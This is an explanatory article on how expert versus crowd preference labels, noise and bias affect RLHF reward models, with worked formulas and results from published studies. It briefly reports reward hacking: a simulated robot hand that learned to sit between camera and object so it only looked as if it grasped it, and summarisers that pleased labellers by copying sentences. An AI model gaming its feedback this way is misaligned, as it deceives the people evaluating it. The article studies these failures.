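# Few Biased Expert Labels or Many Noisy Crowd Labels: How Label Quality Shapes Reward Models

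## How comparisons by people become a reward model

A reward model scores the output of an AI system, such as a chatbot's answer or a video in a feed. Developers fit it to people's judgements and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. They use a learned score because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can say which of two answers is better. For language models, this technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the technique with the success of ChatGPT at its release. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, and remains the one that handles preferences people find hard to put into words.

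A developer can collect judgements from a few specialists, who are consistent but expensive and may share their profession's biases, or from many ordinary people, who make more mistakes. Which is better depends on how the errors affect the reward model, and that depends on how training turns comparisons into scores.

### From one comparison to a trained system

A rater reads a question and two answers, A and B, and marks A as the better one. That record is a preference label. It means only that the rater judged A better than B, and both may be wrong, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers A, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers often reduce this rating to a simple choice between A and B before training.

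To get from such records to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1.39 gives 80% and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

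The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt x and an answer y. Developers adjust it until the choices in the data become as probable as possible, which means making this loss small, on average, over all the labels:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

Suppose the model scores A 1.39 higher than B. The loss is 0.22 for a label that favours A and 1.61 for a label that favours B. Each label pushes on the gap with a force equal to the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice, so a label for A widens the gap with force 0.2 and a label for B narrows it with force 0.8. If 80 of 100 raters choose A, the pushes balance at 16 on each side and the gap stays at 1.39. The amount of disagreement among raters therefore determines the size of the gap. The loss is the same whether raters disagree because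 their tastes differ or because some of them click carelessly.

Training the reward model is the second of three steps in the standard pipeline. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, contractors first demonstrated how to respond to prompts, in a dataset of about 13,000, and the team trained a language model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The reward model learned from the pairs of answers in each ranking, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. In the third step, the language model, now called the policy, answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the score. These prompts had no human labels, so the raters' judgments, including their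 mistakes, reached the policy only through the reward model.

An unrestrained policy would drift towards any odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how much each unit of movement costs. The penalty goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where raters picked the best of four continuations of a text. OpenAI kept it for InstructGPT as a guard against over-optimisation, which means raising the reward model's score past the point where true quality stops improving. (Training against the score can also enlarge the errors that labels leave in it.)

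This objective has an exact solution, which *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) writes out for a recommender. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A score gap of 1.39 between two answers therefore multiplies the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's by four when β = 1, and by sixteen when β = 0.5. The same exponential applies to any error in the score.

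Recommender systems apply the same principle to different data. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), systems in the industry commonly predict the chance that a user will briefly engage with each item, then show the item with the highest chance. A click or a few seconds of watching serves as the preference label. These signals are abundant but don't directly show whether the user was satisfied, so some platforms now ask users. Li and colleagues, nearly all of them at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, report that questionnaires appear on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of them, or less than one reply per 10,000 views. They trained one part of the ranking model on pairs of videos ordered by behaviour and another on pairs ordered by questionnaire replies, using the Bradley–Terry form of loss for both, and used the second part to guide the first. In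 a seven-day test on 5.1% of traffic, "satisfied" replies rose by 0.9% in one setting and 0.5% in another, and watch time also rose. The test compared the new model with the whole existing system, so it does not separate the effect of the questionnaires from that of the added model components.

Meta and Netflix do something similar. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model of users' interests that learns from surveys. Viewers rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Netflix's ranker uses reward models more simply. In *GenRec* (2026), separate reward models estimate how strongly a short engagement is associated with long-term satisfaction, and the training loss gives more weight to engagements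 with higher scores. In the survey-based systems, users rather than specialists provide both the scarce, careful labels and the plentiful ones.

### Experts, trained annotators and crowds

Trained annotators do much of the labeling, but writers on label quality often leave them out and contrast only "experts" with "the crowd". An expert label comes from someone with professional or specialist knowledge of the subject, such as a doctor who compares two pieces of medical advice. A trained-annotator label comes from someone the developer has instructed and checked for the task, who may have no specialist knowledge of the subject. Crowd labels come from paid non-specialists or ordinary users and are usually collected in bulk.

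InstructGPT's raters were trained annotators. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful outputs. It gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) cites a more typical crowd, the roughly 25,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who produced about 14 million annotations for the image collection ImageNet. It also counts the labels behind ChatGPT as crowdsourced, whereas Lambert describes the datasets for the most popular language models as the product of professional workforces. Both descriptions fit because these annotators fall between experts such as doctors and untrained members of the public, so a finding about them is weak evidence about either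 group.

Training does not guarantee consistency, either. The usual measure is inter-rater agreement, which is how often two raters give the same judgement. OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier summarisation project, the researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The samples were modest and the questions were hard and open-ended, so the gap between the two contractor groups may mean little. Even with perfect samples, agreement would be a poor guide to correctness, because people who share a misconception agree with each other.

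### Noise, bias and shared error

Label noise is rater error that is independent from one label to the next and has no consistent direction. A tired rater who misreads one answer in ten produces noise. Label bias is error in the same direction across many labels, so collecting more labels does not remove it. Lambert's examples include a preference for long answers and for answers that flatter the user's opinions. A shared error is a mistake that many raters make on the same items for the same reason, which is effectively a bias on those items.

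*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which raters all made the same error. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and the raters judged its attempts from two-dimensional pictures. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping the object. The error came from the pictures rather than from careless raters, so more raters with the same pictures would have made it too.

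The choice of raters can also introduce bias. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI selected its contractors partly for agreement with the researchers' own judgements, and that roughly half of the contractors came from the Philippines and Bangladesh and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. It is uncertain whether these choices changed the model's opinions. Casper and colleagues also cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically slanted after RLHF, but they call the exact cause unclear.

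Lambert, a practitioner, offers the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while labels from AI models have low noise and high bias. This only compares people with AI models, so it does not show that human bias is small in absolute terms, or whether experts or crowds are more biased.

Comparisons are unaffected by one kind of bias. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the differences between scores, so a rater who overrates every answer equally does no harm, but one who favours some answers over others does.

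### What a budget buys

Suppose a developer wants to estimate one number, say how much better answer A is than answer B on some scale, and averages n labels to get it. Each label equals the true value plus a bias common to all the raters plus independent noise. Averaging leaves the bias where it was and divides the variance of the noise by n, so that

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

Suppose crowd labels have variance 4, no bias and a price of $1, while expert labels have variance 0.25, a bias of 0.3 and a price of $10. The variances and biases are invented to show how the two terms trade off, but the prices are plausible. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, and sometimes at more than $10 per prompt.

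Let B now stand for the budget in dollars. That is enough for B crowd labels, which give an error of 4/B, or B/10 expert labels, which give an error of 0.09 + 2.5/B. The errors are equal when 1.5/B = 0.09, or at a budget of about $17. Expert labels have the lower error below that budget, and crowd labels do above it. In the last column of the table, the crowd labels also have a bias of 0.4, which adds 0.16 to their error at every budget.

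| Budget | Crowd, no bias | Experts, bias 0.3 | Crowd, bias 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.400 | 0.340 | 0.560 |
| $17 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| $100 | 0.040 | 0.115 | 0.200 |
| $1,000 | 0.004 | 0.093 | 0.164 |

With that bias, the crowd has a larger error than the experts at every budget, because its error cannot fall below 0.16, while the experts' error is already down to 0.115 at $100. A crowd with a bias of 0.2 overtakes the experts at $30, but one with a bias of 0.29 does so only at about $254. As the crowd's bias approaches the experts' 0.3, the budget it needs to overtake them grows without limit.

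At a large budget, then, the noise averages out, and the better choice is the group with the smaller shared bias. At a small budget, noise per dollar matters more, and the invented experts have an advantage because a dollar spent on them leaves a variance of 2.5, compared with 4 for the crowd. That advantage depends on the figures chosen for the example. If crowd labels had a variance of 2 instead of 4, an unbiased crowd would be the better choice at every budget. The dollar amounts are tiny because the example estimates a single number and lets the developer buy fractions of a label. A reward model has to learn about a vast range of answers, so it needs a larger budget. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones.

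A developer can get the price in the formula from an invoice and estimate the variance by giving the same item to several raters. The bias is harder to measure because that requires a true value to compare the labels with, and a developer who had the true values would not need the labels.

### What random flips do to a preference

Preference labels are choices between two options, so the simplest model of noise is a flip. Suppose that with probability f a rater's choice comes out reversed, whatever the pair, and let q be the share of raters who truly prefer A. A record in favour of A can then arise in two ways: a true preference for A that survives, with probability q(1 − f), or a true preference for B that flips, with probability (1 − q)f. Together they make

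observed share for A = f + (1 − 2f)q

If q = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the observed share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. A is still ahead, as it would be for any flip rate below one half, but the score gap that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Collecting more labels does not restore the gap, because it only makes the estimate of 0.68 more precise. In this respect, random flipping acts like a bias towards indifference between the two answers.

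Label flips shrink large reward gaps the most. If 99% of raters prefer A, the true gap is 4.6, and a flip rate of 0.2 cuts it to 1.35. At that flip rate, no gap can exceed 1.39, however lopsided the real preference, so an answer that nearly everyone prefers is scored as only moderately better. Policy training divides the gap by β, the weight on the drift penalty, so smaller gaps have much the same effect as a larger penalty, and the policy moves less. A developer can offset part of this by lowering β.

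Flipped labels also increase the number of labels a developer needs. To find out which answer people prefer, the developer has to establish whether the observed share is above or below one half. Flipping multiplies the share's distance from one half by 1 − 2f, here reducing it from 0.30 to 0.18. The number of labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of that distance, so it rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2f)². That is 1.6 times as many labels at f = 0.1, 2.8 times at f = 0.2 and 25 times at f = 0.4. By this calculation, $1 labels are a better buy than flawless $10 labels until about one in three is flipped, which partly explains the appeal of cheap raters. The calculation covers only which answer is ahead, and it assumes that the flips are independent.

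Agreement figures alone cannot determine f. If the same share of raters favoured the leading answer in every pair, OpenAI's 72.6% agreement would correspond to a share of about 84%. That share could come from raters who make no mistakes and a public divided 84 to 16, or equally from a unanimous public and raters who hit the wrong button 16% of the time. Every score would need correcting in the second case, but none would in the first.

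A single flip rate is also a crude assumption. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a richer model, introduced by Dawid and Skene in the 1970s, which gives each rater a table of probabilities for each reported answer given each true answer. If there are two options and every rater makes each kind of mistake at the same rate f, this model reduces to the uniform flip. Dawid and Skene's model still makes the strong assumption that raters err independently of each other given the true answer. It also doesn't allow flip rates to differ between kinds of item, and such differences can distort the order of the scores as well as their size.

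## The case for many ordinary raters

A developer who relies on ordinary raters assumes that most of their mistakes are noise, which more labels can average away. Condorcet's theorem about majority votes supports this approach, as do experiments in which models learned from badly corrupted labels. A separate argument is that a crowd of users resembles the people a system serves more closely than a few specialists do.

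### How a majority can beat its members

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of raters judge which of two answers is better, each is right with probability p, and they err independently. Then

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. If three raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem states that this probability rises towards 1 as n grows if p is above one half, and falls towards 0 if p is below it.

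| Raters | Each right 70% | Each right 55% | Each right 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 78% | 57% | 43% |
| 11 | 92% | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 84% | 16% |

At $1 a label, nine raters from the first column cost $9, and their majority is right 90% of the time. An equally accurate expert charges $10, and the developer can still add more raters. In the last column, adding raters makes the majority less accurate.

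Developers don't need to have several raters label each pair of answers and take the majority. A reward model tends to give similar answers similar scores, so labels on many similar pairs affect the same scores, which move in the direction most of those labels favor.

Some theoretical work on reward models assumes a version of Condorcet's premise. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies labels that record ties and degrees of preference. It assumes that these labels are unbiased on average and justifies this by the "wisdom of the crowd". Under this assumption, individual ratings can be very noisy, but raters cannot share a bias, which is what critics of crowd labels worry about most. Condorcet's theorem has the same weakness, because eleven raters who are all misled in the same way are no more accurate than one.

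### Learning from labels that researchers spoiled on purpose

The second argument comes from experiments. If a model can learn from labels that are mostly wrong, a developer has less reason to pay for clean ones.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) gave an early and extreme demonstration in image recognition. For each correctly labelled picture of a handwritten digit, it added 100 randomly labelled ones, so about 11 labels in every 101 were right, compared with about 10 from pure guessing. A neural network trained on this data still recognised 91% of digits in a correctly labelled test set. With ten random labels for each correct one, another network correctly sorted 85% of small photographs into ten categories.

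The random examples were mostly repeats of the same pictures, so in effect each picture had 101 raters, nearly all of them guessing. A vote on a single picture would usually have failed, because the right digit would get about 11 votes and each wrong digit about 10, and each count would typically vary by about 3. The network succeeded because it combined evidence from thousands of pictures, and the random labels roughly cancelled out.

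The network needed more data to tolerate this noise. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Counting the random labels too, the training set grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000, or 23 times. The share of labels that carried information fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, so the inverse-square rule for flipped preferences in the previous section gives a similar increase of (51/11)², or about 21.5 times. Labels this noisy are therefore worth buying only if they are very cheap.

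Digits have undisputed right answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about preferences. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a more direct test of preferences. They took roughly 8,700 human comparisons, each labeled on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", replaced some of the labels with random points on the scale, and trained a reward model on the result. They scored the model on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks that measure how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher.

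| Labels replaced | RewardBench average | RewardBench safety | RewardBench reasoning | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.897 | 0.804 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.885 | 0.722 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.878 | 0.619 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.668 | 0.452 |

When half the labels were replaced with random ones, the RewardBench average fell from 0.843 to 0.757, still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The drop was smaller than replacing half the labels might suggest, partly because a random label is often right by chance. If the original label favours one answer, its replacement has a 3-in-7 chance of favouring the other, a 1-in-7 chance of being a tie and a 3-in-7 chance of favouring the same answer. Replacing half of these labels reverses only about 21% of them. The team also kept the number of labels fixed, whereas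 a developer who saved money on quality could buy more.

The exact size of the drop deserves little weight. More than half of it comes from the reasoning questions, where the model did better with all its labels random (0.668) than with half of them random (0.619), so something other than label quality must be affecting that score.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call "systematic shift" noise, which moves a label one step up or down the scale with equal probability. Even when they applied it to every label, the reward model performed almost as well as before, with a RewardBench average of 0.846. A one-step move can't turn a preference for A into a preference for B, so the result shows that a reward model can learn from raters who are vague about how much better an answer is, provided they know which answer is better. It doesn't show that reward models can cope with biased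 raters, because the errors were random.

A larger experiment also varied the number of labels. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large existing reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label up to 300,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on these labels. Each small model then selected the answer it scored highest from as many as 8,192 answers to a new prompt, and the large model scored that answer. With perfect labels, the best achievable gain in true score grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labelled pairs.

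The team then made the labels noisy, so that 33.6% of the 300,000 differed from the perfect ones. The same trend held, though the curve fit the points slightly less closely. For the smallest reward model, it explained 95% of the variation, down from 99%. Aouad and colleagues hypothesize, in line with their theory, that in practice noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend shows clearly. They did not measure how many more.

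Two features of this study limit how far it supports using crowds. The label flips followed the Bradley–Terry model, so they were concentrated on pairs of nearly equal quality. A pair with a score gap of 0.1 had its label reversed 48% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 3 only 5% of the time. Mislabeling two nearly equal answers does little harm, but a careless rater would also mislabel easy pairs. The curve also flattens quickly. Going from 150,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds about three quarters as much as going from 600 to 1,200, but takes 250 times as many new labels. Volume is therefore a weaker argument for crowds when a developer already has a large dataset.

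### Labels worse than chance

All these experiments build in the condition that Condorcet's theorem needs. If a researcher replaces labels uniformly at random, the right answer remains the most common one unless every label is replaced. Labels flipped according to the Bradley–Terry model also still favour the better answer in every pair. Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assumed that errors come from a random process rather than an adversary. They also tried making particular wrong digits more likely, and the network still performed well until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. The experiments show that learners can find a faint signal, but they don't test whether real raters supply one.

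Adding raters makes a majority vote more accurate only if raters are right more than half the time, and sometimes they may not be. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, examined two public datasets in which people had compared short recordings of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The simulator scores the hand's performance with a formula, so the team could check each label against it. The labels contradicted the formula 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. Taken at face value, these figures mean the raters were right 40% and 45% of the time. A majority of eleven independent raters would then be right only 25% and 37% of the time, and a developer would do better to reverse every label.

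The labels may be better than they appear, though. Two of the three methods that the team compared scored between 70 and 89 after training on them, while the third scored 4.5 and 14.4. Such high scores would be surprising if people had simply picked the worse movements. Both successful methods also learned from recorded movements of the hand, which may explain their success. People may also have been judging something sensible that the formula leaves out, such as whether a movement looked controlled. Yang and colleagues, however, blame the labels. In a separate test with a simulated four-legged robot, they flipped labels at random. Performance declined gradually at first, then dropped for every method they tried as the flip rate approached 50%.

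The finding means that developers have to check, for each task, that raters do better than chance. That is probably a safe assumption when people compare two restaurant recommendations, but a riskier one when they compare two proofs or two clips of a robot's wrist. Collecting more labels would not reveal the problem, because a large crowd whose labels are right 45% of the time produces a statistically clear majority for the wrong answer. The finding concerns human labels in general, so it does not show that crowds are worse than experts.

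### Votes from the people who use the system

The third argument is that a chatbot is supposed to please its users, so the labels should measure users' opinions, which an expert can only guess at. This argument doesn't depend on errors cancelling.

The main source of ordinary raters' opinions is Chatbot Arena, a free website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models, votes for the better one and only then sees the models' names. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and the total had passed 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

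The number of raters matters as much as the number of votes. Chiang and colleagues compare their Arena data with a preference dataset from Anthropic, in which 143 people produced about 339,000 conversations. That is nearly 2,400 conversations per person, compared with fewer than three on Arena. One rater with unusual tastes can therefore affect a noticeable part of Anthropic's dataset but almost none of Arena's.

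The Arena team used this argument to decide how to test reward models. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues needed trusted preferences to test against. They rejected expert annotators and AI judges because they thought either would introduce bias, and instead used 16,038 Arena votes from 6,120 people. They argue that with so many voters, individual noise averages out and no single person's taste dominates. The prompts are also ones that people chose to ask, and the team can collect a new set whenever models or tastes change.

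Some of their results fit the idea that errors cancel. A reward model called Athene-RM-70B agreed with individual votes only 67% of the time. Yet when the team used it to rank 20 chatbots, its ranking had a 0.93 correlation with the one from the votes. Much of the disagreement on single votes evidently canceled out over thousands of them.

Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's agreement with the crowd predicts how well the resulting chatbot does. They used nine reward models to choose training data for nine copies of the same language model, put the resulting chatbots on Arena and collected 12,190 new votes. A reward model's accuracy in predicting the original votes was the best predictor of its chatbot's performance, and the benchmark's correlation with the final scores reached 0.77. For these nine reward models, higher scores on RewardBench tended to go with less popular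 chatbots. This casts some doubt on the noise experiment above, which used RewardBench to measure the damage.

A correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models is imprecise, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. A more serious problem is that Arena voters supplied both the test and the final result. If they prefer an attractive style to accuracy, a reward model with the same bias will pass the test and then produce a popular chatbot. There is a hint of this in the data. When the team adjusted the final scores for style, the crowd-based measures predicted them slightly less well, while measures based on checkable answers to maths, coding and other questions predicted them as well as before. The team's benchmark includes those questions as well as the votes, and the team acknowledges that people do not always prefer the correct answer.

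Chiang and colleagues had earlier compared crowd votes with expert judgements. Crowd and expert agreed on 72.8% to 83.1% of comparisons, depending on the expert and the models involved, while two experts agreed with each other on 79.4% to 89.8%. The team attributed the gap mostly to crowd mistakes. This is a good result for a single unpaid vote, and it suggests that Arena's voters are usually well above 50% accuracy on the questions they ask.

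The case for crowd labels depends on whether they are judged against experts' verdicts or users' wishes. If experts' verdicts are the standard, crowd labels are a cheap and slightly worse substitute, and the case for them has to rest on averaging. If users' wishes are the standard, a rater who disagrees with an expert may not be mistaken, and agreement with experts is no longer evidence of quality. Supporters can defend either position, but a developer has to decide which one applies. Experts' verdicts are surely the right standard for a question about drug doses, and users' wishes for the tone of a birthday message.

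Even where users' wishes are the standard, the users of one website do not represent the public as a whole. By January 2024, 77% of Arena's conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese and no other language reached 2%. About a third of the English prompts that Aouad and colleagues sampled from a later Arena dataset were about coding. People who visit a site to compare chatbots are likely to know more about them than most people do, and to ask harder or stranger questions. The mix of users also changes over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Arena's voters as a large and changing public, and in the 16,038 votes that Frick and colleagues used, English was down to 55% and Russian was up to 11%, though differences in sampling may explain some of the change.

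Averaging cannot remove a bias that Arena's visitors share, so Frick and colleagues go too far when they call their data an unbiased estimate of real-world human preference. Still, 6,120 self-selected volunteers who write their own prompts are probably a better guide to what chatbot users want than the 40 or so contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT. A company's survey of its own users is a better guide still, but only a few users reply.

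## The case for fewer and more careful labels

Some developers prefer to buy fewer labels and make each one reliable. A careful label carries more information than a careless one, so they need fewer. Labelers who lack the training, time or tools to find certain mistakes will also miss them, and adding more labelers with the same limits won't help.

### How many careless labels a careful one replaces

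The earlier rule for flipped labels, with p for the chance that a label is right, gives an exchange rate between careful and careless labels:

careless labels per careful label = ((2p_careful − 1) / (2p_careless − 1))²

Published agreement figures suggest how large the ratio can be. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time. OpenAI's researchers agreed 77% of the time with labellers they had trained closely for a summarisation project. If the researchers were always right, one of OpenAI's labels would be worth (0.54/0.26)², or 4.3, of Anthropic's, and a label that was right 95% of the time would be worth 12. These ratios are rough, because the two groups judged different things and researchers make mistakes, but they suggest that training can pay for itself even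 if it doubles or triples the price of a label.

Adding more labels from careless raters can't replace careful labels on pairs where those raters are right less than half the time. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs of answers. In 80 of them the better answer is fairly clear, and an ordinary rater picks it 80% of the time. In the other 20 the worse answer contains a persuasive mistake, and an ordinary rater picks the better one only 30% of the time. One ordinary rater gets 70 pairs right on average. A majority vote of eleven gets about 81 right, and a vote of a very large crowd gets 80, because it gets all the clear pairs right and all the deceptive ones wrong. A single specialist who is right 90% of the time on every pair gets 90 right on average. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI encountered something like the deceptive pairs early on.

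### Summaries that pleased the labellers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI trained models to summarise texts using 60,000 human comparisons. The labellers rated the summaries very highly, but the models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source and skip irrelevant openings. The researchers suspected that the labellers relied on simple rules of thumb, and a copied sentence is hard to fault if the rater is mainly checking for false statements.

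In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) traced the problem to a mismatch between what the researchers meant by quality and what the labellers judged. They gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and kept comparing the labellers' choices with their own. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. With about 65,000 comparisons, hardly more than in 2019, the team trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose summaries people preferred to the original human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%.

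Better labelling probably helped, but the project doesn't show by how much, because the team also used newer and larger language models and filtered the texts. The labellers learned to match the researchers' judgements at least as well as the researchers matched one another's (77% agreement versus 73%). This kind of training teaches labellers a particular group's idea of a good summary, whether or not that idea is right.

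### The worst fifth of a crowd dataset

Wang and colleagues searched for bad labels in the conversations that Anthropic's crowd workers had judged. They trained ten reward models on the same labels, each time in a different random order. For every pair of answers, they subtracted the score of the rejected answer from the score of the chosen one and averaged this gap over the ten models. They called this average "preference strength". It was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had trained on those labels.

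Two examples illustrate the measure. In a pair with a strength of 9.16, a user asked for a singer's home address, and the rater preferred a refusal to an answer that supplied it. In a pair with a strength of 0.003, a user wanted a running routine, and both answers only asked what sort of running or programme the user had in mind, so a rater probably had little basis for choosing between them.

The team also had GPT-4 relabel a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of the pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength.

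Next, the team sorted the training pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group alone. Models trained on either of the two lowest groups did worse than guessing. Models trained on the next two learned almost nothing, with accuracy of about 50%, and the other six groups were useful. When the team reversed the labels in the lowest 20%, those pairs produced a better model. The answers in those pairs were therefore informative, but the raters seem to have ranked many of them the wrong way round.

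Simple averaging works poorly when errors are this concentrated. Wang and colleagues found that traditional methods for noisy labels suited the data poorly because they usually assume that every item has the same error rate. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much damage the bad labels do in practice, because a model trained only on pairs that contradict the rest of the dataset was almost bound to do badly. In ordinary training, those pairs are mixed with about four times as many others.

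The team found the errors without experts, using the ten reward models trained on the crowd's own labels. The experiment therefore supports cleaning a crowd dataset at least as strongly as replacing the crowd.

### Skywork's checked labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took the idea much further. The team, at Skywork AI, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of the pairs, AI models had written the prompts, the answers or both. They then used a small amount of human checking to decide which labels to keep.

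The first stage took eight rounds and covered just under a million pairs. AI models first described each pair: the kind of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good answer should do, and how to judge this particular case. Human annotators then decided which answer was better. They had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI models on other points, but had to make the final judgement themselves. These labels formed the gold set.

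AI models labelled a larger set, and the team trained a reward model on it and tested the model against the gold set. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, the system fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If the reward model gave the right choice a probability p above one half, the system fetched 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so four at 60% and one at 90%. AI models labelled the new pairs using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and the cycle began again. Most of the new labelling therefore went to the kinds of question the reward model handled worst.

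The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. One filter kept a pair if the best reward model so far agreed with its label, and otherwise sent it to the AI judges. Another kept a pair if a reward model trained only on human-checked labels agreed with its label and either the AI judges or the best reward model did too. This left about 26 million pairs. When people inspected samples, they agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of those to reverse one, compared with 71% and 60% when two older reward models were used as the filter.

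The human effort was small by comparison. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Each label took ten seconds to five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70, so the gold set probably cost $10,000 to $70,000, not counting the AI models or the authors' own unpaid labelling. Even at $0.70, a checked label cost less than the $1 or more that Lambert gives for a typical human preference label.

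The team tested the method on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. The scores below are averages over several reward-model benchmarks. For the third column, the team also reversed pairs that the checks had rejected and put them back into training. The last column shows the same process with AI filtering and no human guidance.

| Data so far | Uncurated | Curated | Curated, with reversed pairs | AI filtering only |
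|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| After round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| After round 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 |
| After round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 |

In the second stage, the team added another 12 million uncurated pairs, and the model still did no better than the one trained on the starting set. Curated pairs brought their largest gains in that stage. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The final model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, or 88.6 with reversed pairs included, against 73.8 for the earlier open model.

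Human raters didn't label the 12 million wasted pairs, because the team had put every pair with an original human label into the first stage. Many public labels of this sort come from AI models, and Lambert's rule of thumb is that such labels have low noise and high bias. The result fits that rule, since that many extra labels should have helped if their errors had been independent noise. It doesn't show that crowd labels are biased in the same way.

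### Care, tools and expertise

A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of careful labeling. The same annotators checked three similar batches of pairs under different conditions, and the team measured how much each batch improved a reward model with a starting score of 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
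| Also the AI-written description and guideline | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

This is probably the best evidence for the position, because the people were the same and only their working conditions changed. Trained annotators who simply read two answers and chose one added almost nothing. Before any checking, the three batches had already produced reward models up to 0.6 points apart, so the 0.4-point difference could be chance, but the 3.2-point difference is too large to explain that way.

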